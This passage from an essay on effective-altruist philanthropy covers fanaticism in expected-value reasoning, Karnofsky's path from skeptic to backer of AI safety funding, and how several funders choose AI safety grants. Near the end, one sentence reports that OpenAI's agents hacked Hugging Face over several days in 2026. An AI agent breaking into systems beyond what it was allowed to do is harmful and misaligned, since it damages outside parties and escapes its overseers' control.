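| Skeptical prior | Yes | Yes, unless credence falls at least as fast as the claimed payoff grows |
| Itemized adjustments | Yes | Yes |
| Funding bar | Yes | Yes |
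| Cap on uncertain arguments | No | Not if the argument is unreliable |
| Budget split among worldviews | Only within each share | Only within its own share |

A funder who adopts a skeptical prior still maximizes expected value but discounts the estimates that go into it. This protects the funder from extravagant claims if a claim ten times larger is at most a tenth as believable, but the funder would have to be completely certain that this condition holds. Suppose a funder is 99.9 percent confident in a prior that meets the condition, but gives 0.1 percent credence to one on which every claim, however large, has a 1 in a million chance of being true. A claim to save X lives then has an expected value of at least X divided by a billion. For large enough claims, the expected value depends mainly on the least skeptical prior to which the funder gives any credence.

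Even a perfect prior does not lower the expected value of a gamble with known odds. If a fair lottery offers a 1 in 10<sup>30</sup> chance of an enormous good, the funder has no exaggerated claim to discount. Funders who rely on a prior can therefore doubt Pascal's mugger while still accepting fanaticism in principle.

Itemized adjustments and funding bars also keep expected value as the goal, so a project with a large enough possible payoff can still win funding under either one. This hardly matters for GiveWell's programs, because their possible benefits are limited.

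Karnofsky's cap on uncertain arguments works like a limit on value and has some of the same drawbacks, such as hiding real differences between very large claims. A funder that applies a cap separately to each decision also risks the result in the 1,000 futures example, where a series of choices that look sensible adds up to a certain loss.

The cap applies only to unreliable arguments, whereas bounded value applies to everything. Karnofsky was willing to take long shots with reliable odds, and if he would do so however long the odds, he accepts fanatical bets. The cap therefore has fewer drawbacks than bounded value, but it mainly addresses bad evidence rather than fanaticism itself.

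Splitting a budget among worldviews avoids the problem in a different way, because the funder never compares the stakes in one worldview with those in another. Beckstead and Thomas also show that if people handle moral uncertainty by maximizing expected value across theories, any credence in a reckless theory makes them reckless overall. A funder who instead divides money according to credence limits that theory to its share of the budget.

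Fanaticism can still arise within one cause's share of the budget. Suppose a funder sets aside $100 million for catastrophic risks and maximizes expected value with it. One proposal, for pandemic research, has a 1 in 100,000 chance of saving a billion people. Another, to secure the distant future, has a 1 in 10<sup>20</sup> chance of making 10<sup>40</sup> future lives possible. The second has the higher expected value by a factor of 10<sup>16</sup>, so it would receive all $100 million if it could use the money. Splitting the budget limits the damage to other causes but doesn't help the funder choose between these two proposals.

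### Whether poor reasoning justifies a cap

Some funders accept expected value in principle but want to cap the influence of extreme claims because people reason badly about them. Good evidence supports this premise. Wilkinson cites a study in which jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1 in 100 chance of a false match as with a 1 in a million chance. In another study, many people considered an operation with a 1 percent chance of permanent harm no worse than one with no risk. In a third, subjects wouldn't pay anything to insure against a 1 percent chance of a catastrophic loss.

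The last two of these mistakes work against speculative grants, because a funder who treats a small but real risk as zero would spend too little on preventing disasters. Wilkinson uses these mistakes to argue that people shouldn't trust their intuition that fanaticism is absurd. They are also a reason for funders not to dismiss a 1 percent risk because it feels remote.

Being unable to judge small probabilities does not necessarily lower an estimate. As Russell's dialogue about Pascal showed, the right correction depends on the size and direction of the errors, and a large enough payoff can outweigh that correction.

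A better argument for a cap is that applicants will claim higher stakes if a foundation rewards them for it. Once every applicant promises to protect 10<sup>15</sup> future lives, the foundation can no longer use that number to tell them apart. It will do better to rank them by their track records, their plans and the chance that their early steps succeed. A funder who maximizes expected value therefore has good reason to adopt a cap in advance.

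That justifies ignoring the size of claims when ranking applicants who all make huge ones, but it doesn't settle how the whole group compares with malaria nets. If one applicant in a million can protect 10<sup>15</sup> lives, funding a random applicant would protect a billion lives on average.

Poor reasoning behind estimates can justify a cap only over a range where larger claims turn out to be true proportionally less often, and no record covers claims about 10<sup>40</sup> lives. A funder who insists on a cap for claims of any size has adopted a different goal, rather than correcting mistakes in an expected value calculation.

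### How the choice of rule reorders causes

In 2023 Rethink Priorities, whose figures for animals' moral weight featured in the dispute over hens, released a model that compares global health, animal welfare and extinction risks, along with a report by its researcher Laura Duffy on risk aversion. The report distinguished between mainly wanting to avoid the worst possible states of the world, wanting to avoid spending money that makes no difference, and wanting to avoid acting on uncertain probabilities. With moral weights close to the group's own, cage-free campaigns did more than ten times as much good per dollar as malaria nets under almost every rule for handling risk. The ranking of work on extinction risks depended much more on the type of risk aversion.

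An invented example with three $10 million grants shows how this happens. A grant for nets is certain to save 2,000 lives. A grant for a policy campaign has a 10 percent chance of saving 50,000. A grant for research has a 1 in 100,000 chance of averting a catastrophe that would kill a billion people. The table gives each grant's score under five rules, and how many lives would have to be at stake for the research to outscore the nets. Scores are comparable only within a row.

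| Rule | Nets | Campaign | Research | Lives at stake for research to beat nets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximize expected lives saved | 2,000 | 5,000 | **10,000** | 200 million |
| Ignore chances of making a difference below 1 in 10,000 | 2,000 | **5,000** | 0 | No number is enough |
| Square the probability of success | **2,000** | 500 | 0.1 | 20 trillion |
| Maximize the expected square root of lives saved | **45** | 22 | 0.3 | 20 trillion |
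| Count lives saved in the worst 1 percent of futures ten times | 2,180 | 5,450 | **100,000** | 22 million |

Each grant ranks first under at least one rule, although the probabilities and payoffs never change. The last row assumes that the catastrophe would occur in one of the worst futures and that the other two grants do equally well in all of them. A funder who wants above all to prevent terrible outcomes then favors the long shot even more than someone who maximizes expected value does. A risk-averse funder may therefore favor speculative grants or be skeptical of them, depending on which risk it wants to avoid.

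The rules that square the probability or take the square root of lives strongly favor the nets here, but they only increase the number of lives that must be at stake for a fanatical bet to win. The research would win if 20 trillion lives were at stake, and people who count future generations often use larger numbers than that. Of the five rules, only the one that ignores small chances excludes every such bet, and it has the problems described above.

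### The danger of maximizing

In September 2022, Karnofsky made a more practical argument in the essay *EA is about maximization, and maximization is perilous*. EA stands for effective altruism, the movement that tries to do the most good. He argued that maximizing any one thing is dangerous unless it is what matters most, because a maximizer will sacrifice everything else for it. People who want to do the most good disagree deeply about what the good is, and someone who pursued one answer without limits could easily justify lying, breaking promises or harming others. Karnofsky thought most people in the movement avoided this because they were moderate and had other values, and he wanted them to stay that way.

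This doesn't show that expected value theory is false, because a perfectly informed maximizer would take the harm from lost trust into account. But Karnofsky was worried about people who have an incomplete idea of the good and considerable confidence in their own calculations. For them, a firm rule against fraud might produce better results than deciding each case by its estimated consequences.

Sam Bankman-Fried, who founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and was then one of the largest donors to effective altruist causes, had defended the opposite attitude earlier that year. In a March 2022 interview, the economist Tyler Cowen described a game with a 51 percent chance of doubling the world's value by creating a second Earth and a 49 percent chance of destroying everything. Cowen asked whether he would play, and keep playing double or nothing. Bankman-Fried said he would, provided that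 the new worlds were as valuable as the original and didn't interact with it.

Each round multiplies the expected value by 0.51 × 2 = 1.02. After ten rounds it is 22 percent higher than at the start, but the chance that anything survives is about 1 in 840. After 100 rounds it is about seven times the original, and the chance of survival is less than 1 in 10<sup>29</sup>. This is the stepwise argument with much worse trades. Someone who maximizes expected value without a limit should never stop.

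FTX collapsed in November 2022, and a jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud a year later. His answer to Cowen doesn't show why he committed the fraud, and expected value theory doesn't imply that he should have stolen from customers. But the game is a useful test of discounting practices because its odds are known. There would be no exaggerated claim for a skeptical prior to correct, and a cap on unreliable arguments wouldn't apply. If a foundation played the same game with its endowment, a budget split would at least keep part of the money out of the bet.

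## How AI safety became a large part of philanthropic budgets

Karnofsky first heard the claim that advanced AI could cause a global catastrophe in 2007, the year GiveWell began. In a 2010 post for GiveWell, he wrote that AI carried enormous risks and that it was a shame so many people laughed at the subject. He didn't think the Singularity Institute, the nonprofit where Yudkowsky worked, was a strong opportunity for donors. By late 2026, the funder that grew out of GiveWell expected to commit more than $1 billion to AI safety in a single year.

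### The 2012 refusal

In 2012, Karnofsky explained on Less Wrong why GiveWell still wouldn't recommend the institute. The institute wanted to work out how to give a vastly superhuman AI "Friendly" goals, meaning goals compatible with what people want. Karnofsky had three main objections to this plan:

- Even if 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked the theory, he thought an all-powerful AI built on it would still turn out disastrously more than 90 percent of the time. Complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them along the way.
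- The institute assumed that advanced AI would be an agent, which acts on its own to achieve a goal. He expected it to be a tool, like Google Maps, which suggests a route and leaves the choice to the driver.
- He saw a more than 90 percent chance that AI would develop in some way that made the distinction between Friendly and unfriendly goals irrelevant.

Multiplying the first and third figures gives less than a 1 percent chance that the theory would both matter and work. Someone who counts all future generations could accept that discount and still support the institute. But Karnofsky also thought that if the institute's work affected the risk of extinction at all, it would raise that risk, because the work encouraged people to build agents. A skeptical prior centered on zero can't produce that conclusion, since it shrinks a positive estimate toward zero but never makes it negative.

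Karnofsky also objected to the organization itself. He thought it argued poorly, avoided testing its own abilities, and claimed special insight into rationality without achievements to match. It had also lost $118,803 to theft in 2009, more than a fifth of that year's budget.

His skeptical prior mattered most in two judgments. He took the lack of impressive endorsements as a sign that experts had good counterarguments, even if he didn't know what they were. He also continued to reject the argument that "even a chance" of success was enough, as did the institute's leading figures. A donor without this prior would still have had to answer the objections to the plan and the organization.

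Karnofsky suggested that donors committed to reducing extinction risks set money aside for future organizations instead of giving to the institute just because it was the only one available.

Luke Muehlhauser, then the institute's executive director, agreed with much of the criticism of its past competence. Commenters on the post, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, were less convinced by its distinction between tools and agents. One, a system administrator, described routinely taking programs that answered questions reliably and letting them act with as little human input as possible. AI companies have since done much the same with their models, so the post's objection based on this distinction has held up poorly.

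### What changed by 2016

In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) described how he went from skeptic to advocate. His most important question had been why so few people with relevant expertise seemed worried about AI. After moving to San Francisco in 2013, he met more people who worked in the field. Most of their colleagues weren't interested in the risks but didn't seem to have concrete reasons for dismissing them.

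Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* was a better test. Karnofsky had skimmed it before publication and thought its message was very similar to the institute's. He would have strongly predicted that AI researchers would ignore or attack it. Instead, the prominent AI researcher Stuart Russell agreed that there was a problem, and Karnofsky found the published criticisms unconvincing. None of the AI researchers he read used his argument about tools. Reports from a safety conference in Puerto Rico in early 2015 then convinced him that the strong counterarguments he had imagined didn't exist.

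Karnofsky had given the experts' silence too much weight. Suppose researchers had a 90 percent chance of saying nothing if they had a good rebuttal, and an 80 percent chance if they had never thought about the question. Their silence would then be weak evidence that they had a rebuttal, with a likelihood ratio of only 9 to 8. He concluded that no academic field had the relevant expertise, and that nobody had clearly thought about the risks more than Bostrom and the institute's staff.

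New evidence about AI itself also weakened his case for tools. His longer account, *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind Over the Last Several Years*, explains that progress in deep learning and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to earn rewards, made agents look easier to build than he had expected. That progress also made the inner workings of AI systems look harder to understand.

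His view of measurement changed more gradually. He was once pessimistic about any project that couldn't improve through repeated trial and error. But in a review of 100 claimed philanthropic successes, and in his own reading of history, he found more people who had succeeded mainly by reasoning than he expected. He no longer thought feedback was essential, though he still preferred projects with good feedback and still wanted to investigate an argument thoroughly before acting on it.

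He said the most important factor was a change in how he interpreted expert opinion. He also said his social circle, including his housemate Nick Beckstead, had a minor influence. The more time he spent with people worried about AI, the less their case resembled Pascal's mugging. They usually tried to show that the key scenarios had a probability of at least 1 percent, or at least 10 percent.

That May, Open Philanthropy had made AI a priority. Karnofsky's case focused on transformative AI, which *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* roughly defined as AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, he estimated at least a 10 percent chance that it would arrive within 20 years. He considered that estimate moderately robust, and an estimate of at least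 1 percent highly robust.

His biggest doubt had long been whether anyone could do useful work so early. He now believed some was possible, though he was still quite unsure how much. He also didn't think a globally catastrophic accident was likely. But he thought the stakes more than justified the work, even with only a 10 percent chance that it would be relevant within 20 years. This is an expected value argument like the ones he had criticized, but people can examine the evidence for a 10 percent chance, and he wasn't relying on a possibility just because no one could rule it out.

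Open Philanthropy also sought the opinions of 35 AI researchers it didn't know well, and 25 had spoken to it by the time Karnofsky wrote. It found fewer strong skeptics than it expected, but a few prominent researchers who were probably very skeptical declined to talk. One of Karnofsky's reservations was the danger of an "echo chamber."

### Three early grants

In October 2017, Open Philanthropy gave $3.75 million over three years to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (formerly the Singularity Institute), according to *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)*. The grant averaged $1.25 million a year, more than twice the institute's 2009 budget. Karnofsky had noticed improvements in how the institute was run.

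The same year, Open Philanthropy recommended $30 million for OpenAI, then a nonprofit, and received a seat on its board. According to Hoffman's *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, this was more than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. Hoffman thought OpenAI mainly gained an endorsement of its claim to be working on safety.

People who think OpenAI has made the world more dangerous see the grant as a mistake, but the harm it did depends on what would have happened without it. In the forum discussion *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, someone who had gone over the history with Karnofsky thought OpenAI would almost certainly have started anyway. They thought it more likely that OpenAI would have raised money again and created its for-profit company sooner.

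Another commenter compared OpenAI's research to drawing balls from an urn, where each draw costs $1 million and has perhaps a 1 percent chance of producing a very impressive model. If OpenAI had no other money, $30 million would give it a 26 percent chance of at least one success. But its original funders had pledged up to $1 billion. If it already had the full amount, enough for 1,000 draws, it was almost certain to succeed, and another $30 million would raise its chances by only about 0.001 percentage points.

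The benefits are just as hard to establish. Karnofsky used the board seat to encourage OpenAI's leaders to think about safety and governance, but nobody can easily show what they would have done otherwise. Shrinking an estimate toward zero doesn't help much with a grant like this, because people disagree about whether its effect was good or bad.

The $250,000 grant from 2019 looks much better. It supported the program that became ML Alignment & Theory Scholars (MATS), which trains people for careers in AI safety. Its first group had five fellows and no permanent full-time staff. According to Coefficient Giving's March 2026 letter, MATS now runs several groups a year, each with around 100 people, and reports that more than 80 percent of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security.

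Those results may overstate the program's effect. MATS accepts only 4 to 7 percent of applicants, and many people that talented and interested might have found such jobs anyway. Coefficient Giving also picked MATS as an example because it did well. Berger, who wrote the letter, disclosed that his wife had joined the MATS staff in December. Still, the grant was so small that it could be excellent value even if MATS changed the careers of only a minority of its alumni.

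### From $46 million to more than $1 billion

Coefficient Giving has published two sets of figures for its AI safety giving. The smaller figures cover technical research, such as finding ways to make AI systems behave as intended. The larger ones, in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, also include security and field-building, which means training people and developing organizations.

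| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI safety research | $46 million | $157 million | Not given separately |
| Research, security and field-building | $168 million | $351 million | On track for over $1 billion |

If both sets count grants the same way, technical research rose from 27 to 45 percent of the larger total, while the rest grew from $122 million to $194 million. That total was about a third of everything Coefficient Giving directed in 2025, and it doesn't appear to include all of the organization's work on AI policy.

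In March 2026, Berger warned that AI giving might not increase dramatically that year. In August alone, Coefficient Giving committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025. Some of the largest grants last two or three years, so a year's commitments don't equal that year's spending. The expected total for 2026 is close to the amount Coefficient Giving committed to GiveWell's recommendations for the same year, which it raised from $175 million to $1 billion in July.

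Coefficient Giving cites two main reasons for the increase. First, it says transformative AI may arrive sooner than many experts used to expect, perhaps within a few years, pointing to rapid technical progress, AI systems that write software, and the fast-growing revenue of AI companies. Second, it expects much more money to enter the field and wants organizations to start hiring and planning now so that they can use the money well.

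That second reason has little to do with the strength of the evidence about AI risk. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports Berger's projection that wealth from AI could add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI went public. Anthropic had gone public by late November, according to *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (Chen, 2026).

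The budget for AI safety is tied to the value of AI companies. Chen asks how likely those companies are to lose about 80 percent of their value within two years, and suspects that the largest donors are heavily exposed. One commenter on a draft guessed that the chance was above 10 percent. Another pointed out that a crash might matter less because safety funding would be worth less if AI progress slowed. That is reassuring only if a fall in share prices means slower progress. Investors could also lose money because competition drives down prices while the technology keeps advancing.

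### When the probability is no longer tiny

Karnofsky said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that there is a more than 50 percent chance that AI will be able to do all the key tasks in scientific and technological research this century. A funder who agrees can take AI seriously without relying on a tiny probability. But the probability that one grant prevents a catastrophe is still small, because it is the product of several other probabilities.

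Suppose a funder considering a $10 million grant thinks that transformative AI has a 10 percent chance of arriving soon, that it would then have a 10 percent chance of killing all 8 billion people alive, and that the grant has a 1 in 10,000 chance of preventing this. The grant's overall chance of success is 1 in a million, so it prevents 8,000 deaths in expectation. If the chance that transformative AI arrives soon rises to 50 percent, the overall chance rises to 1 in 200,000, and the expected number of deaths prevented rises to 40,000. Spending the same money on malaria nets would prevent 2,000 deaths.

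The research beats the nets in both cases, even without counting future generations. The higher estimate also exceeds the threshold of about 1 in 360,000 from Tarsney's argument about uncertainty in the rest of the world, assuming this uncertainty spans about a billion lives. Above that threshold, even some funders who reject expected value would have reason to choose the research.

But this result depends mostly on the last guess, the chance that the grant prevents the catastrophe. If that chance is 1 in a million instead of 1 in 10,000, the grant prevents only 400 deaths in expectation, even with the higher estimate for AI, and the nets prevent far more. A funder can learn little about that chance from rapid progress in AI. Rapid progress may even lower it, since research and training programs take years to produce results. MATS, for example, took about six years to grow from five fellows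 to its present size.

### Whether the skepticism cost too much

On one reading, Karnofsky's skepticism delayed valuable work. Open Philanthropy began funding AI safety in 2015, three years after he rejected the institute and eight years after he first heard the argument. Berger now emphasizes how early grants compound. If a field doubles every two years once funded, starting three years late leaves it at about 35 percent of the size it would otherwise have reached at any later date.

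But money alone might not have produced that growth. When Open Philanthropy did start, it struggled to find enough talented people and a clear strategy, and in 2016 Karnofsky still saw few projects ready for funding, so its early grants went mostly to training and research centers. A funder could have begun that work in 2012 without giving to the Singularity Institute, but it would have had to build much of the field itself.

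The delay in investigating may have done more harm than the delay in giving. Karnofsky discussed AI risk with its proponents for years, mostly in his own time, but GiveWell Labs didn't begin even a brief formal investigation until January 2014. Asking AI researchers earlier whether they had strong counterarguments would have taken very little effort. Karnofsky seems to have drawn a similar lesson, writing in 2016 that he hoped to recognize the next such cause faster and would spend more time on important arguments that sounded "wacky", though he still wouldn't bet on them without a thorough investigation.

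The opposite reading is that the skepticism worked as intended, because Karnofsky gave the claim more weight as the evidence improved. He changed his mind in response to events he hadn't predicted, such as the reception of *Superintelligence*, and the funding came later. Some of his 2012 doubts also look reasonable now. He distrusted theory that nobody could test, and Coefficient Giving tripled its technical research funding in 2025 partly because better AI systems had made experiments more useful.

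This reading is slightly too generous to Karnofsky. A good prior should change with the evidence, but he had misread an important part of the evidence he already had. He didn't think he had been unreasonable. He recalled changing his mind gradually because of new observations, not because of a logical fallacy or hidden motive, though he admitted he had no good way to check.

It's also unfair to judge a skeptical policy only by a claim that later gained support. Suppose GiveWell had heard arguments for 20 unusual, neglected causes, and only one of the causes turned out to be important. Waiting three years before funding any of them would have delayed progress on that cause by three years and avoided wasting money on the other 19. Nobody seems to have listed the unusual causes GiveWell rejected and checked how they turned out.

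Berger's own skepticism lasted for years. He spent most of his career at the organization on global health and wellbeing, and he initially doubted that AI risk work was as important or tractable as his colleagues believed. Each year he half expected AI progress to slow, and each year it didn't. In March 2026 he wrote that people who expected powerful AI soon had made much more accurate predictions than he had. He also noted that financial bubbles grow when people expect a trend to continue because it has continued so far.

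Because Open Philanthropy divided its budget among worldviews, its AI team could fund speculative work while Berger, who later became chief executive, still had doubts.

### Too little or too much

Dividing the budget may also have kept AI spending too low. Under the logarithmic returns described earlier, a worldview given 10 percent credence and stakes 1,000 times as large would receive about 99 percent of the money, but AI safety received about a third in 2025. People who think the stakes can be compared across causes and are that high can fairly object that Coefficient Giving gave up a great deal of expected value.

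The budget doesn't seem to have been the main limit, though. Berger wrote that a shortage of useful approaches held back technical safety research until early 2025, and Coefficient Giving says it is now limited mostly by staff time. A funder with a much larger AI budget might have hired more grantmakers sooner, but it couldn't have spent 99 percent of its money well on AI in 2015.

The philosopher David Thorstad thinks that common estimates of the value of reducing existential risk are far too high. One of his arguments concerns what happens after the present danger. Suppose each century is worth the same amount and humanity faces a risk of extinction r in every century, including this one. The expected number of centuries it survives is then (1 − r)/r. If a project reduces this century's risk by a fraction f, the expected number rises to (1 − r + fr)/r, so the gain is

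(1 − r + fr)/r − (1 − r)/r = f

If the risk of extinction is 20 percent per century, humanity can expect to survive four more centuries. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth, from 20 to 18 percent, adds only a tenth of a century, because the risk returns to 20 percent in the next one. Cutting a 1 percent risk by a tenth adds the same amount. Astronomical estimates of the value of reducing risk therefore need a further assumption, usually that the risk will soon fall to a very low level and stay there.

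This is a serious objection to estimates that count trillions of future lives, but it has less force against the estimate for the $10 million grant above, which counted only people alive today. Thorstad also doubts the arguments that AI will rapidly improve itself far beyond human abilities. If he is right, a catastrophe would be less likely as well as less harmful. Recent progress in AI has made that doubt harder to maintain, but faster progress doesn't by itself show that AI will escape human control. A group of OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face over several days in 2026, which is some direct evidence of that danger. Neither the progress nor the hack shows how much a grant can reduce the risk.

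## How AI safety grants are chosen

AI safety funders mostly rely on the judgment of people they trust, because the field has no agreed unit for comparing grants. Coefficient Giving's global health staff can compare a lead scanner with a vaccine by the years of healthy life each adds. An AI safety grant might pay for experiments on AI models, a summer school or advice to legislators, and nobody can measure how much any of these lowers the chance of a catastrophe. Funders' procedures differ in how many trusted people have to agree and in how a judge's enthusiasm affects the funding.

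### Counting research years

Some people have tried to create a unit of measurement for part of the field. In 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, published a model that compared student programs by how many quality-adjusted research years they produced per dollar. A year counts for more if the researcher is more capable or the topic matters more to safety.

For example, suppose a program spends $1 million to train 50 students, and 10 percent of them become safety researchers who otherwise wouldn't have. Each stays in the field for ten years, and each year counts as half a standard research year. The program then produces 50 × 0.1 × 10 × 0.5 = 25 adjusted years, at $40,000 each. If it changes the careers of only 2 percent of the students, the cost rises to $200,000 per adjusted year.

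A survey of graduates can show how many work in the field and how long they stay but, as with MATS, not how many would have done so without the program, the input that changed the result fivefold here. A better check would follow applicants who narrowly missed a place. Even a well-tested model of this kind would only help a funder choose between training programs. To compare a training program with a policy group or with malaria nets, the funder would still have to guess how much a year of research reduces the risk.

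### Two people's approval at Coefficient Giving

A typical AI safety grant at Coefficient Giving now needs active approval from only one person besides the lead investigator, who examines the proposal. The organization wanted the people who know most about a grant to make more of the decisions. It also removed steps that caused delays, especially for grants clearly above its funding bar.

Coefficient Giving approved a $10 million initial grant to help Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medal-winning mathematician, set up an institute that encourages top mathematicians to work on AI safety. The approval came 12 days after the first conversation. Coefficient Giving also approved $160 million, its largest AI safety grant, for Resolution, a new organization led by Geoffrey Irving that will work on making AI systems behave as intended. Staff recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood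 Research, a technical lab, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress.

It isn't clear how much rough calculations contribute to these decisions. The announcement gives the importance of the work and confidence in the teams as reasons for the grants, but doesn't estimate the risk reduced per dollar. In Coefficient Giving's March letter, Berger says that staff are sharing AI tools for cost-effectiveness calculations, but doesn't say whether the AI safety teams use them.

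Berger also describes a change that makes such calculations harder to apply. The organization has traditionally tried to make the last dollar do equal good in each of its funds. He now wants staff to spend more of their effort taking responsibility for a whole problem and, if necessary, recruiting someone to found an organization to work on it. Many of the best grants were far above the bar only after staff had done this work, and a funder can't rank a proposal that doesn't exist yet. Berger also worries that funders who work this way may start treating grantees almost as subcontractors.

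An investigator with an extreme view of a project's value has to persuade only one colleague. How much this check helps depends on whether the two make different mistakes. Suppose each would approve one weak proposal in five. If their mistakes are independent, both will approve only one in 25, but if they always make the same mistakes, both will still approve one in five.

### The S-process

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) uses more judges and a formula. Its main funder is Jaan Tallinn, an early developer of Skype. In SFF's "S-process", short for simulation process, several recommenders each draw a curve for every applicant, showing how much good the next dollar would do at each level of funding. They set the value of the first dollar, the amount beyond which more money would be useless, and the shape of the curve in between. An algorithm then has the recommenders take turns assigning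 small sums, such as $1,000, to whichever applicant has the highest remaining value on their own curves. The algorithm includes money from other recommenders when it calculates that value.

Suppose Alice and Ben each direct $200,000, and all of their curves are straight lines that fall to zero.

| Applicant | Alice's curve | Ben's curve | Grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training program | Starts at 10, zero at $400,000 | Always zero | $200,000 |
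| Tests of AI models | Starts at 6, zero at $300,000 | Starts at 8, zero at $400,000 | $127,000 |
| Speculative theory | Always zero | Starts at 20, zero at $100,000 | $73,000 |

Ben's first $60,000 goes to theory. After that, another dollar for theory is worth 8 to him, the same as the first dollar for testing, so he starts dividing his money between the two. Alice also likes testing, but Ben has already paid for the part she values most, so she spends everything on training. Theory receives $73,000 even though Alice thinks it is worthless.

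Now suppose Ben decides that theory might save the entire future, and raises the value of its first dollar from 20 to 1 million. Theory's grant rises only to $100,000, because he still believes it can't use more. If he also decided that it could use $10 million, it would get all of his $200,000 but none of Alice's money. The algorithm never compares Ben's units of value with hers, so each recommender is like a worldview with its own share of the budget.

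The curves also give applicants a reason to ask for more. If a recommender draws a straight line down to zero for a group that could use $1 million, the value of another dollar has fallen by half at $500,000. For an equally promising group that could use only $600,000, it has fallen by five sixths at the same point.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's S-Process generally favors applicants that at least one recommender is excited to fund, so its results don't represent the group's average opinion (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2023). The fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) reports that twelve recommenders in three tracks recommended $34.33 million. Of the $1,607,000 recommended for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Karnofsky had declined to recommend in 2012, $1,561,000 came from the three recommenders in the Freedom Track. This doesn't prove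 that the other nine disliked the institute. One of them, Nate Soares in the Main Track, was its president, and the process is supposed to keep people from funding applicants with whom they have a conflict of interest.

SFF also added a simulated recommender that averages everyone's curves. It directed $3.58 million, with nothing for the institute but $676,000 of the $919,000 for FAR AI, a safety research group. An applicant that many people like moderately can therefore do well even if few rank it first.

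One recommender's influence has no fixed limit, because Tallinn decides how much to defer to each one. SFF had expected the Freedom Track to direct $2 million to $4 million, but it directed $13.99 million, nearly as much as the six people in the Main Track combined. A recommender with extreme views can't take money from the others through the algorithm, but can get a bigger budget by convincing Tallinn.

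The curves also depend on how much attention recommenders can give each applicant. In 2026, they had about 200 applications to skim and were told to expect about 30 hours of work, an average of at most nine minutes per application. SFF required them to form opinions on only 50. *SFF is very suboptimal*, a 2026 post by one of the recommenders, describes a colleague whose curves at first implied that no applicant could make good use of more than $1.7 million. The colleague changed some of the curves after the author objected. A recommender who may have been that colleague replied that the figure made more sense in context but endorsed the rest of the criticism.

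In *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reports consistently spending more than the expected 30 hours on the process, sometimes several times more. He has taken part four times and still views it positively overall, but thinks it was breaking down because there were so many applications.

### Lightcone Commons

In 2026, Oliver Habryka, who runs the nonprofit Lightcone Infrastructure, launched a version of the S-process that lets several funders work together. *Lightcone Commons*, his announcement of the platform, says he expected grants of about $20 million in the first round. Tallinn had offered $10 million if other funders matched it, and Dustin Moskovitz had offered about $5 million.

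Each evaluator ranks projects in the order they would fund them, and each funder ranks evaluators, projects or both. When two funders want to fund the same project, they split its cost in proportion to their total budgets. Suppose one has $3 million and wants to give a project up to $100,000, while another has $1 million and wants to give up to $150,000. They pay $75,000 and $25,000 of the first $100,000, and the second funder pays the remaining $50,000.

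An evaluator who thinks a project is a trillion times better than the next best can only rank it first and keep it there for longer. Doing so can use up the money that funders have entrusted to that evaluator, but not the money entrusted to others. Nobody can veto a grant that someone else wants to make.

Evaluators earn 2 percent of the money they direct, so someone who directs $3 million earns $60,000. The fee pays for their time, but it also gives them a reason to recommend projects funders already like.

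### Scores, regrantors and private advice

The Long-Term Future Fund, which mostly makes small grants to individuals and new projects, averages its managers' scores instead. In *What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like?*, Zhang and Parikh (2023) write that a lead investigator scores each application from −5 to +5, and other fund managers may add scores. The fund approves the grant if the average passes a threshold, which had ranged from 2.0 to 2.5 but was 2.9 in August 2023. An application with scores of 5, 2 and 1 averages 2.67, so it would have passed earlier that year but failed in August.

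Managers score applications mainly on how likely they are to deserve funding, not on cost-effectiveness, and they score less carefully when the answer is obvious. A manager who thinks a project is a thousand times better than a typical good one can give it no more than a 5. But if nobody else scores the project, its average is also 5.

As with Coefficient Giving's global health bar, the threshold depends on how much money is available. Zhang and Parikh invented typical grants to show what different budgets would buy over six months. With $1 million, the fund might pay a physics PhD student $7,500 to move into AI safety. With $10 million, it might also pay $2,000 for a student to present a paper at a conference, even though the managers didn't think the research was especially valuable.

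The AI Risk Mitigation Fund's *Our grantmaking process* describes the same scale, with a threshold of about 2.5 to 3. The Long-Term Future Fund is closing, partly because other funders now make many grants of the kind it once made almost alone, according to *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* (2026). Its managers planned a last round for late 2026. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* (2026) describes a successor with a full-time team that aims to be fast and tolerant of failure. The new fund's grants are usually between $10,000 and $150,000, according to EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund*.

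Manifund, founded in 2023, gives budgets to people called regrantors, who can each fund a project without asking the others. The money can arrive within days. The platform moved about $6 million in 2025 through 234 grants, an average of roughly $26,000, and expects to move a similar amount in 2026. A regrantor with an extreme view can spend an entire budget on one project, but the grants are public, so others can criticize the choice.

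Longview Philanthropy mainly advises large donors, who make the final decisions, though it also runs its own funds. It directed more than $60 million in 2025, and its running total rose by about $177 million in the first half of 2026. Longview sends reports on its private funds only to donors, which lets it support confidential projects but prevents outsiders from judging the results. No formula limits how much a donor can give because of an argument about astronomical stakes that both the donor and the adviser find convincing.

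### One enthusiast or one opponent

| Procedure | Can one enthusiast secure a grant? | Can one opponent stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving, typical grant | Only with another person's approval | Yes, if the opponent is that person |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Usually, within the recommender's budget | No, unless the opponent is the funder |
| Lightcone Commons | Yes, if a funder backs the evaluator | No |
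| Long-Term Future Fund | Only if the average score is high enough | Often, with a very low score |
| Manifund | Yes, within the regrantor's budget | No |

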